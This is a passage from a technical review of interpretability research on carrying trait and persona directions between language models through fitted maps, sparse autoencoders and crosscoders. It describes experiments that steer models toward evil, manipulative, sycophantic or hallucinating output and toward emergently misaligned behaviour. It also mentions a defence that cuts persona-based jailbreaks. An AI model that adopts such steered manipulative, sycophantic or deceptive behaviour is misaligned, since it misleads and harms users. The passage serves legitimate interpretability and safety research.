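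None of these concepts is a persona. Truthfulness concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether a character tends to be honest. Sentiment is close to the broad split between pleasant and unpleasant traits, so its transfer is weak evidence about finer distinctions, such as warmth versus sycophancy. The steering tests for both measured the probabilities of given answers or words, whereas a persona shows in how a model writes whole responses. The experiment shows how to test the transfer of a persona direction but doesn't establish how well one would transfer.

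### Maps need relevant text

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* suggests that some of the missing steering effect could come from fitting maps on neutral text. In that study, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) carried directions between 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They measured recovery:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0},$$

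where $E_0$ is the result without the direction. One direction made models refuse harmless requests. Another picked the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, either from ARC, a set of science exam questions, or from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
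| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task itself | 102% | 88% | 98% |

The added prompts had no labels. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to reach 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%.

The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions. Similarly, a map fitted on users' questions may not work well for carrying a warmth direction that comes from a model's replies.

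Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect with a coverage score. Ridge regression reproduces a direction well only if the training text varies enough along it. If the text's total squared variation along one axis is $s^2$, the map keeps a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\alpha)$ of the direction's component along that axis. Coverage is the direction's remaining length divided by its original length.

Suppose a direction has equal components along two axes, and the map keeps 90% of one and 20% of the other. Coverage is $\sqrt{(0.9^2+0.2^2)/2}\approx0.65$. Even if the two models have identical activations, the carried direction will be about 32 degrees from the original, entirely because of the choice of text. In the refusal tests, average recovery was 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

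Maps also extrapolate badly to subjects they weren't fitted on. A map fitted on one subject had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new questions from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight subjects. A single map fitted on all nine reached 0.47, so the one-subject maps failed because they were fitted without text from the other subjects, not because the models don't correspond.

These results make it plausible that Sadeghi and Becker's steering ratios would rise if the data used to fit the maps included some unlabeled text about the concepts. Rerunning their test with such text would measure any increase. Armstrong and colleagues did not steer with their correctness and sentiment directions, so their results do not test this.

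They also sent those directions forward through the map, even though they used them for scoring. This is legitimate because they aimed to reproduce the target's own difference in means, not to preserve the source's probe. The mapped direction can be a good probe only if the target's difference in means is one too, and in Gemma-3-12B that difference would not have been a good probe.

### Rotations and more flexible maps

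A more flexible map predicts activations better but may distort the relations between them. For models trained on different languages, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that affine maps had a lower squared error than rotations (0.439 against 0.689), but rotations were better at matching sentences to their translations. An affine map can reduce its error by shrinking axes that it predicts poorly, which changes the angles between activations.

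Murphy and Brostow's study shows how far a rotation can go between model families. They worked in "Jacobian space", where each word has a vector that shows how to change an activation at a given layer to make the word more likely. If $u_t$ is the vector that scores word $t$ at the output, and $J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, then the word's vector is

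$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

Murphy and Brostow tested 17 base models. Adding a word's vector also changes the probabilities of other words. For example, adding the vector for "dog" makes "puppy" more likely. For about 2,500 other words, they compared the changes produced by the vector carried over from another model with those produced by the target model's own vector. The correlation was 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late layers. Ridge regression gave 0.85 and 0.78, while rotations fitted on mismatched words gave 0 or less.

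The study's 92% figure is the rotation's correlation divided by ridge regression's. It does not mean that a carried vector has 92% of the effect of the target model's own vector. Rescaling individual axes in addition to rotating closed most of the remaining gap between the two methods.

A vector in Jacobian space is a gradient, so under a general change of coordinates it converts like a probe, even though the researchers used it for steering. Rotations avoid this conflict because they convert probes and steering vectors the same way. The results support using rotations for word directions, but it isn't clear that they extend to traits, which depend on many words and on the whole response. Sadeghi and Becker found that rotations did about as well as ridge regression for probing in ten of twelve comparisons, but they did not test rotations for steering.

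### How a map can manufacture agreement

Adding relevant text helps a map, but fitting one directly on trait directions can produce a perfect match between unrelated models. Put $n$ trait directions from each model into the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$. If A's directions are linearly independent, which 20 directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always are, then

$$M=V_BV_A^{+}\quad\text{gives}\quad MV_A=V_B,$$

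where $V_A^+$ is the pseudoinverse. Every carried direction lands exactly on its counterpart. The same would happen if someone had shuffled the trait names in model B.

Restricting the map to a rotation doesn't solve the problem. Twenty random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a rotation can take any set of perpendicular directions to any other set of the same size. A fitted rotation would therefore line up 20 random directions in one model with 20 unrelated directions in the other, with an average cosine above 0.99.

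A map fitted on text can go wrong in the same way. If there are fewer texts than coordinates and no penalty, the map can reproduce every training activation exactly. If those texts include the ones that define a direction, the carried direction will necessarily be the target's own. Researchers should therefore use different texts to fit the map and to extract the direction. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, prompts from other datasets still raised recovery for refusal from 54% to 88%, so most of the improvement did not depend on using the same dataset.

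Testing on held-out traits reveals when a map has only memorized its training directions, as long as near-synonyms stay on the same side of the split. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) divided 171 emotions into five groups and fitted a separate rotation for each split. It then checked whether each carried vector landed closer to its own counterpart than to the other emotions. A further check used source and target vectors from stories on different topics, which removes errors due to shared text. The paper notes that such a map covers only the space spanned by the emotion vectors. It may not work for a trait such as honesty, which could lie largely outside that space.

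### Controls for steering

A carried direction can change the target model's behavior even when the two models' representations don't match. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Within a model, the misalignment direction changed 21 to 51 of 115 test cases, while random directions changed at most 2. Directions carried across four model families also reduced misaligned output, by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random directions of the same size and directions at right angles to the carried one reduced it by about as much.

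This test could not detect whether the models represent misalignment in the same way, so the result doesn't show that they represent it differently. One possible reason is that a behavior is easier to suppress than to produce, because almost any large disturbance may interrupt it. Armstrong and colleagues' test instead required the target model to start refusing harmless requests, which random directions almost never caused.

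It is just as important to measure the success rate without steering. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal in which carried vectors had a success rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the targets' own (native) vectors. The rate without steering was 65.7%, so the native vectors added only 2.3 points. Carried vectors appear to work 4% better than native ones if one divides the raw rates, but more than twice as well if one subtracts the baseline first. Neither comparison is very informative when the native effect is so small, and the difference between carried and native vectors was not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding targets whose own direction barely works.

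| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No steering | The target would have shown the behavior anyway |
| Target's own direction | The trait can't be steered at this layer and strength |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Random source direction sent through the map | The map turns any direction into the trait |
| Map fitted on mismatched texts | The result doesn't depend on a real correspondence |
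| Traits left out of the fitting | The map has memorized the directions |

Another useful control for persona traits is to carry a different trait's direction from model A to model B. If A's warmth direction makes B as sycophantic as A's sycophancy direction does, the transfer may reflect only a general push toward pleasantness.

### Interpreting success and failure

If a carried direction passes these controls, the trait's direction in one model can be linearly converted into one that moves the other model's output toward the same trait. The carried direction need not point the same way as the second model's own direction. When Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions into Gemma, the carried directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, yet steered about 70% as strongly. Gemma's own direction probably contains a large component that has little to do with sentiment.

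A high cosine can be equally misleading, so the cosine between a carried direction and the target model's own direction needs its own null baseline. The researchers built one by shuffling the labels on the source model's texts before computing its direction. In some model pairs, 5% of these meaningless directions, once carried over, had cosines above 0.66 with the target's own direction.

Failure is harder to interpret, because it has at least four possible causes.

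Researchers can detect a poor map by checking $R^2$ and coverage on text that shows the trait. They can also replace the target model's activations with ones converted from the source model and measure how much the target's predictions change. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues found that choosing the source with the smallest change raised average recovery from 54% to 67% when the map was fitted only on ordinary questions.

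For the same two models, the choice of layers can decide whether transfer works. Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction had no effect at a quarter or half of the model's depth, at any strength tested, but at three quarters it made the model refuse every harmless request. A direction carried into the middle layer would therefore have failed however similar the models were. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found no rule for choosing layers that was best for every pair.

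A carried direction can appear to fail only because it was applied too weakly. Refusal directions began to work at strengths that varied eightfold between target models, even after scaling by the size of each model's activations. Comparing the carried and native directions over a range of strengths, with matched side effects, makes this mistake less likely.

**A real difference** between the models becomes a credible explanation only after the other explanations have failed. The strongest case would be a trait whose direction is reliable in both models and steers each of them, but does not transfer either way, while other traits transfer well at the same layers with the same map. The map would also need to fit new text about that trait. Even then, the two models' representations of the trait might be related nonlinearly. In Armstrong and colleagues' models, a nonlinear map raised $R^2$ by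 only 0.05, so nonlinearity seems unlikely to explain a large failure, but they did not test persona traits.

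## Matching features through sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A fitted map converts whole activation vectors from one model to another but doesn't show which parts of the vectors correspond. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break activations into smaller parts called features, which researchers can try to match one by one. Training an SAE doesn't require a list of traits, so it can also reveal differences between models that nobody thought to test for. The main difficulty is that two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features.

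### From activations to features

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of coefficients $z_i$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Training brings this sum close to the original activation while keeping few coefficients active. Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients (an L1 penalty), while TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest. A feature is one direction together with its coefficient. Dictionaries often hold tens of thousands of features, many more than the number of coordinates in the activation. To label a feature, researchers or a language model read the passages where its coefficient is highest.

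### Pairing the features of two models

Features have no fixed order, so feature 17 in one dictionary has no particular link to feature 17 in another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by the tokens on which they are active:

1. Run the same text through both models and record every feature's coefficient on every token.
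2. For each feature in one model, find the feature in the other whose coefficients correlate with it most strongly.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top five tokens share no keyword, and pairs that reuse a feature.
4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in the same order and compare the two sets.

The last step matters because two features can be active on the same tokens even if their directions relate differently to the directions of other features. The researchers compared the directions with RSA and with singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA reduces each set to its main axes, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the sets, and averages those correlations. It is less strict than RSA because it allows one space to be stretched relative to the other.

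| Comparison | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 11) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 21) | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its chat version (layer 12) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Either pair of models, with features paired at random | about 0.01 | below 0.001 |

The RSA scores are far below Jeong's for emotion vectors, but the two aren't comparable because most of the thousands of feature directions are probably nearly orthogonal to one another.

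Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features with related meanings. For 24 pairs of emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs. For 35 pairs in two Gemma models, it was 0.60, compared with 0.12 when shuffled. They chose these features by looking for keywords such as "rage" among the top tokens, so the result is more about emotion words than emotional dispositions.

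All of these scores describe only the features that remained after filtering, typically about 20%, so a high score is possible even when most features have no counterpart in the other model. The method also required both models to use the same tokenizer.

### Two dictionaries from one model

An unmatched feature may reflect a difference between the SAEs rather than the models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated this effect by training SAEs on one model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the random seed. They matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

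Two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42% of their features on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, while two with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. The unshared features were often meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

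Training more SAEs on the same model still leaves many features unmatched. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. If each of the other eight had an independent 42% chance of containing a given feature, only $0.58^8\approx1.3\%$ of features would be unmatched. Some features therefore recur in almost every run, while others rarely do. A persona study could train several SAEs on each model and compare only the features that recur.

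A comparison between models also needs a same-model baseline, which is the share of features that match between two SAEs trained on the same model. This baseline serves as a ceiling, like the noise ceiling for trait directions. A 25% match between two models is close to the ceiling if the baseline is 30%, but far below it if the baseline is 80%. The baseline should also pair features by correlated activations, so that both comparisons use the same matching rule.

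Lan and colleagues' baselines varied widely. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.376 at matching layers, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. Those SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs used in the main comparison. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94. A low score between models can therefore come entirely from poor SAEs.

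A shared seed can raise agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues used SAEs from this collection, so the shared seed may have raised the agreement they found between models of equal width, such as Gemma-2-9B and its chat version.

### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on two models at once. It averages the outputs of two encoders and keeps the largest coefficients. Two decoders then use the same coefficients to reconstruct both activations:

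$$\hat x^A=\sum_i z_i d_i^A,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_i z_i d_i^B .$$

Each feature has a direction in both models, so the models can have different widths. If the feature matters to only one of them, its direction in the other should be short. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests that the feature is shared, and a value near 1 suggests that it is exclusive to model A. For example, lengths of 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B give a value of 0.9. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) divides each length by the square root of the model's width, so that a wider model doesn't appear to use every feature more.

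Training choices can raise or lower this measure. Shared features reduce reconstruction error for both models, so a dictionary of limited size tends to fill up with them. However, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* also warns that an L1 penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

A feature's directions in two models may have equal length but play different roles. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore also uses the angle between these directions to sort the features shared by a base model and its aligned version. The angle is meaningful because the aligned model inherits the base model's coordinates. For models with different architectures, "shared" means only that one coefficient helps reconstruct both models' activations on the same text.

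The common coefficient also guarantees that a feature is active in both models together, so this shared activity isn't evidence that the models agree. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem using a single dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. SPARC, an earlier method, gave higher correlations than SharedSAE when the active features were selected jointly for all the models, but lower correlations when they were selected separately for each model.

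During training, SharedSAE selects features using one model alone half of the time. Its dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Its features also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as features matched after separate training. Part of this agreement comes from the training objective, because the loss rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another's coefficients. Still, the result suggests that much of the mismatch between separate SAEs doesn't come from differences between the models.

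### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the crosscoder to make it better at finding differences. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A ($I_A$), features for model B ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). Its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_x\Big(\big\|x^A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\!\! z_i d_i^A\big\|^2+\big\|x^B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! z_i d_i^B\big\|^2\Big)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} .$$

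The last term revives features that have stopped activating. A feature in $I_A$ has no direction in model B and receives no training signal from B's error, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

The main experiment compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 features with 5% reserved for each model. The training data consisted of 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Where the tokenizers split text differently, the researchers extended the token windows until both contained the same text. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the activation at "1989" is paired with the one at "9". This worked for over 99% of text samples.

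In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, though usually with more false positives. It also beat a crosscoder with designated shared features, a variant that *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also uses. The comparison with this variant was somewhat unfair because the variant forces each designated feature to have the same direction in both models, while the test gave the two models different coordinates.

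### Rebuilding Llama's persona vectors in Qwen

To check that the shared features really line up, Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to carry persona vectors from Llama to Qwen. They extracted vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behavior with Chen and colleagues' pipeline. For each vector $v^A$, they chose the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosines with it, and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

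$$v^B=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_{i\in S}w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v^A).$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original vector and used it to steer Qwen.

| Persona | Best single-feature cosine | What the best feature responds to | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture, sexual violence and sadism | Dark, nihilistic replies in Llama; manipulative, predatory replies in Qwen |
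| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal, professional or technical writing | Both models invented Nobel Prize winners |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | First-person emotional language with narcissistic personalities | Excessive agreement and flattery in both models |

The best cosines are low but far above chance. Among about 118,000 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine with a given vector would be about 0.07.

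Ten weak matches can also add up to a good approximation. If the features' Llama directions $d_i^A$ have unit length, the same weights give a vector in Llama whose cosine with the original is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\big\|\sum_i w_i d_i^A\big\|}.$$

The paper lists all ten cosines for each persona, so the only unknown is how much the features overlap.

| Persona | Cosine if the ten features are at right angles | Cosine if every pair has a cosine of 0.1 |
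|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinating | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Sycophantic | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The approximation could therefore be fairly good or rather poor. Researchers could find out which, without using Qwen, by rebuilding each vector from Llama's own directions and computing its cosine with the original.

The meaning of the features is a bigger concern. Those for evil make sense, since they include manipulation, fraud and domination. But the top four for hallucination concern formal writing, corporate language, numbered lists and punctuation in structured data. Steering with them might make Qwen write like a reference work, which could lead it to invent facts even if it doesn't share Llama's representation of hallucination. None of the ten features for sycophancy has a label that mentions agreement or flattery. A feature for dramatic, introspective prose appears in both the evil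 and hallucinating lists, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest it may reflect roleplay in general.

The transfer is weaker evidence than they claim that the crosscoder has aligned the two models, because they report only example responses, without trait scores. The test also lacks three useful controls: vectors built from ten random shared features, vectors built for a different persona, and Qwen's own persona vectors.

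The examples make it plausible that some combination of shared features can push both models toward similar behavior, but they don't establish that Qwen normally uses this combination when it is sycophantic. The case for a shared representation would be much stronger if the rebuilt vector had a high cosine similarity with Qwen's own sycophancy vector and steered Qwen about as well.

### What "model-exclusive" can mean

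Reserving a feature for one model doesn't prove that the other model lacks it, so Jiralerspong and Bricken added a test based on steering. They converted a feature's direction into the other model's coordinates with a separately trained fitted map. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the converted one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, using three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" The exclusivity score is

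$$E=6-\text{similarity},$$

so a feature scores 5 if the two effects have nothing in common.

Features from the reserved sections scored 5 more often than the 500 features with the most extreme decoder norms for each model in a standard crosscoder. Several of the high scorers corresponded to recognizable differences in behavior:

- In Qwen, one feature controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer.
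- In Llama, one feature made the model assert American superiority.
- In a second comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a feature for refusing copyright-related requests and another that made it identify itself as ChatGPT.

For the first two features, the researchers steered each model on 30 prompts and found almost no effect in the other model. The Chinese feature appeared in all five crosscoders they trained with reserved sections, and the American feature appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one on Hong Kong's status, were less reliable.

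Most features labeled exclusive have no such explanation. Those with a score of 5 include Llama features for hiking trails and winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and a web programming framework. Both models probably represent hiking trails. The crosscoder reserves a fixed 6,554 features for each model, and these will learn something useful for reconstruction however much the models differ.

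The loss doesn't prevent both models' reserved sections from learning the same concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found such duplicates for violence, sexual content, hacking and psychological manipulation, the last of which is close to a persona trait. Finding a manipulation feature in Qwen's reserved section would therefore be weak evidence that Llama lacks one.

The exclusivity score may also be too high for some features because the conversion formula wrongly adds the map's offset, as Bello and colleagues' conversion did. In three of the paper's five detailed examples, Qwen's steered output drifted into repetitive sentences about "the user", although the original features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. The offset could have caused this, but so could general incoherence under strong steering. Repeating the test without the offset would help distinguish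 the two causes.

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the label to describe a particular representation, not the concept itself, which the other model might represent across several features. In one of their examples, steering made Qwen3-8B describe itself as "trained by OpenAI", so the model can express an OpenAI identity even if it has no single feature for it.

For a persona trait, the label becomes informative if the feature recurs across seeds, no similar feature appears in the other model's reserved section or the shared section, and conversion fails while other features transfer well. Researchers should also run the same procedure on two copies of one model with different coordinates, where any feature that scores 5 must be a false positive.

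### Features of the default Assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for features specific to the default Assistant in one model, then checked their main findings in another. They recorded the SAE features of Gemma-3-4B-IT while it answered as itself, played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) or wrote stories. They kept features that differed between these settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering.

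Across three layers, 15 of the remaining features made characters act like the Assistant. Some made a character validate the user's feelings or keep offering help, and others made it describe itself as an AI. Features for the Assistant's behavioral traits were active on average in 82% of ordinary replies and 57% of roleplay replies, but in at most 2.2% of stories.

Danilov and colleagues report the same overall pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also have features that activate during immersive roleplay and storytelling. When users express strong emotions, these features can also activate in the default Assistant, immediately in Gemma but only over several turns in Llama.

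The two models agree in the kinds of features they have and when those features are active, but this doesn't show which Gemma feature corresponds to which Llama feature. Researchers could look for matching pairs by running both models on the same conversations, correlating the features' activity, and comparing the correlations with those between two SAEs trained on one model.

Danilov and colleagues found many of their features on the tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's, and each model family marks this boundary differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment procedure skips special tokens and whitespace, so a crosscoder trained with it would miss most of these positions. A study of the default Assistant would need to pair these boundary positions explicitly, for example by matching the last token before each model's reply.

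SharedSAE is another option because Ognev and colleagues can attach a post-trained model to their dictionary without changing the existing features. If two chat models used the same features when answering as the Assistant, those features would be natural candidates for a match. But the dictionary comes from base models, so it may lack features that form only during post-training. Poor reconstruction of the chat models' activations at the start of a reply would suggest that such features are missing.

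## What post-training changes in the directions and in the default Assistant

If a chat model is less sycophantic than its base model, post-training may have rotated the sycophancy direction, so that the model represents the trait differently. It may instead have moved the default Assistant toward less sycophancy along an unchanged direction, or weakened the direction's effect on the output. All three changes can produce the same behavior, but they have different implications for whether two models share a representation.

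### Measuring a turn, a move and a change in strength

A base model and the assistant trained from it share coordinates, so researchers can compare their activations directly. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the unit-length trait directions before and after post-training, $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_1$ the average activations on default answers, and $S(c)$ the trait score when steering at strength $c$. Then

$$\text{turn: }\cos(v_0,v_1),\qquad \text{move: }(\bar h_1-\bar h_0)\cdot v_0,\qquad \text{strength: }\frac{S(c)-S(0)}{c}.$$

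The default Assistant's shift is the difference between the two models' default activations after both are projected onto the earlier model's direction. If each activation were projected onto its own model's direction, a rotation of the direction could be mistaken for a shift in the Assistant. For example, if the default activation stays at $(3,4)$ while the direction rotates from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,0.6)$, the projection rises from 3 to 4.8.

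Steering at a single strength can also mislead, because trait scores run from 0 to 100 and flatten near both ends. In the example below, the score follows an S-shaped curve, $S=100/(1+e^{-x})$. Before post-training, $x$ is −2 without steering, and each unit of steering adds 1.

| What post-training changed | No steering | Old direction, strength 3 | Old direction, strength 6 | New direction, strength 3 |
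|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 73 | 98 | 73 |
| The Assistant moved by −3 | 1 | 12 | 73 | 12 |
| The direction lost half its effect | 12 | 38 | 73 | 38 |
| The direction turned by 60 degrees | 12 | 38 | 73 | 73 |

At strength 3, the old direction works less well after any of the three changes. Telling the changes apart requires the unsteered score, results at several strengths, and the new model's own direction.

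### Where the default Assistant sits among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* is the most detailed study of the default Assistant's position. Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the 275 roles, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the tested model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it.

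The researchers kept each of the first two groups if it had at least ten answers. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of a group's answers to get a role vector, so a role such as "robot" could yield two vectors. Each of the three models yielded between 377 and 463 vectors.

The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With $r_i$ for the role vectors and $\bar r$ for their average, the first component is

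$$p_1=\arg\max_{\|p\|=1}\sum_i\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot p\big)^2 .$$

Each later component is the direction, at right angles to the earlier ones, along which the roles vary most. Four components account for 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The components lie in three different activation spaces, so Lu and colleagues compared the roles' loadings on them. A role's loading is the cosine between its vector and the component. Like the cosines in a similarity matrix, loadings don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so researchers can correlate them role by role, even across models of different widths. Lu and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles.

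| Component | Correlation of role loadings | Correlation of trait loadings |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 for every pair | Above 0.81 for every pair |
| Second | Qwen–Llama 0.89; pairs with Gemma below 0.61 | Qwen–Llama 0.86; every pair above 0.70 |
| Third | Qwen–Llama 0.56; pairs with Gemma near 0 | Qwen–Llama 0.91; pairs with Gemma above 0.72 |

The first role component runs from characters such as a bard or a ghost to roles such as a reviewer or a consultant. Some of the agreement between models on this component is unsurprising, since any competent model writes differently as a ghost than as a consultant. The lower agreement on later components may be partly due to their order. If two components explain similar amounts of variation, one model's second component can correspond to another's third. Comparing the spaces spanned by the first few components would avoid this problem.

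The components were computed without the default Assistant, yet it falls almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine of the top ten components. The Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of the fully played roles to the default Assistant, had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of every model.

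The default's closest traits differed more between models:

| Model | Traits closest to the default | Traits farthest from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

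No trait is among the closest five in all three models. Lu and colleagues describe Gemma's Assistant as emotionally regulated, Qwen's as thoughtful, and Llama's as socially intelligent and warm. This fits the idea that the models arrange characters in broadly the same way but place their Assistants differently among them. However, small errors can change which five of the 240 traits come first. Correlating all 240 cosines between models and repeating the extraction would test the idea more firmly.

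Steering away from the Assistant along the axis also affected the models differently. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did each equally often. Steering can therefore have different results in different models even when their loadings correlate above 0.92.

The Assistant's position also shifts during a conversation. It stayed near the default when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away when they discussed emotional problems or the model's own nature. The latest user message predicted the position of the reply with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77. Two models' defaults are therefore comparable only if both models receive the same messages.

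In Qwen and Llama, preventing activations from falling below a set point on the axis cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on the capability tests. This suggests that a model's position on the axis affects its behavior.

### Before and after post-training

To see how much of this structure exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues ran answers from Gemma's chat model through its base model. The base model's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default Assistant was again at one end of the first component. The two models' vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99. This may be weak evidence that the models represent individual roles similarly, because average activations usually contain a large part that all roles share. Comparing different roles across the two models would show how much of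 the similarity comes from that shared part.

Using the same text for both models also limits what the test can detect. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the answers that the base and chat models write to the same questions. The total change in the default activation is

$$\bar h_1(t_1)-\bar h_0(t_0)=\big[\bar h_1(t_1)-\bar h_0(t_1)\big]+\big[\bar h_0(t_1)-\bar h_0(t_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in how the model represents given text, and the second is the change in what it writes. The Gemma test covers only the first. Much of post-training's effect on character may be in what the model writes, since a base model can represent a helpful answer without being likely to write one.

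A steering test gives some evidence of how the Assistant Axis affects a base model's output. Lu and colleagues added the axis from chat models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Both models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly builds on helpful human characters from pre-training and becomes associated with being an AI later.

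Jeong found similar stability in the relations among 21 emotions. The correlation between the base and chat versions' similarity matrices was 0.985 for Mistral 7B, 0.975 for Qwen 2.5, 0.950 for Llama 3.1, 0.922 for SmolLM2 and 0.918 for Llama 3.2. These values average 0.950, although the paper gives an average of 0.927. They are generally higher than the correlations between models from different families, as expected if post-training mostly preserves the relations learned in pre-training.

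Gemma-3 1B, which is highly anisotropic, was again the exception. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganizes only representations that are still immature, but one small model with unreliable measurements is weak evidence for this.

Here too, both versions read the same passages. Similarity matrices can't detect whether post-training also rotated all the directions together, but the cosine between each emotion's direction in one version and its direction in the other would show this.

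### Which stage of post-training changes the effect

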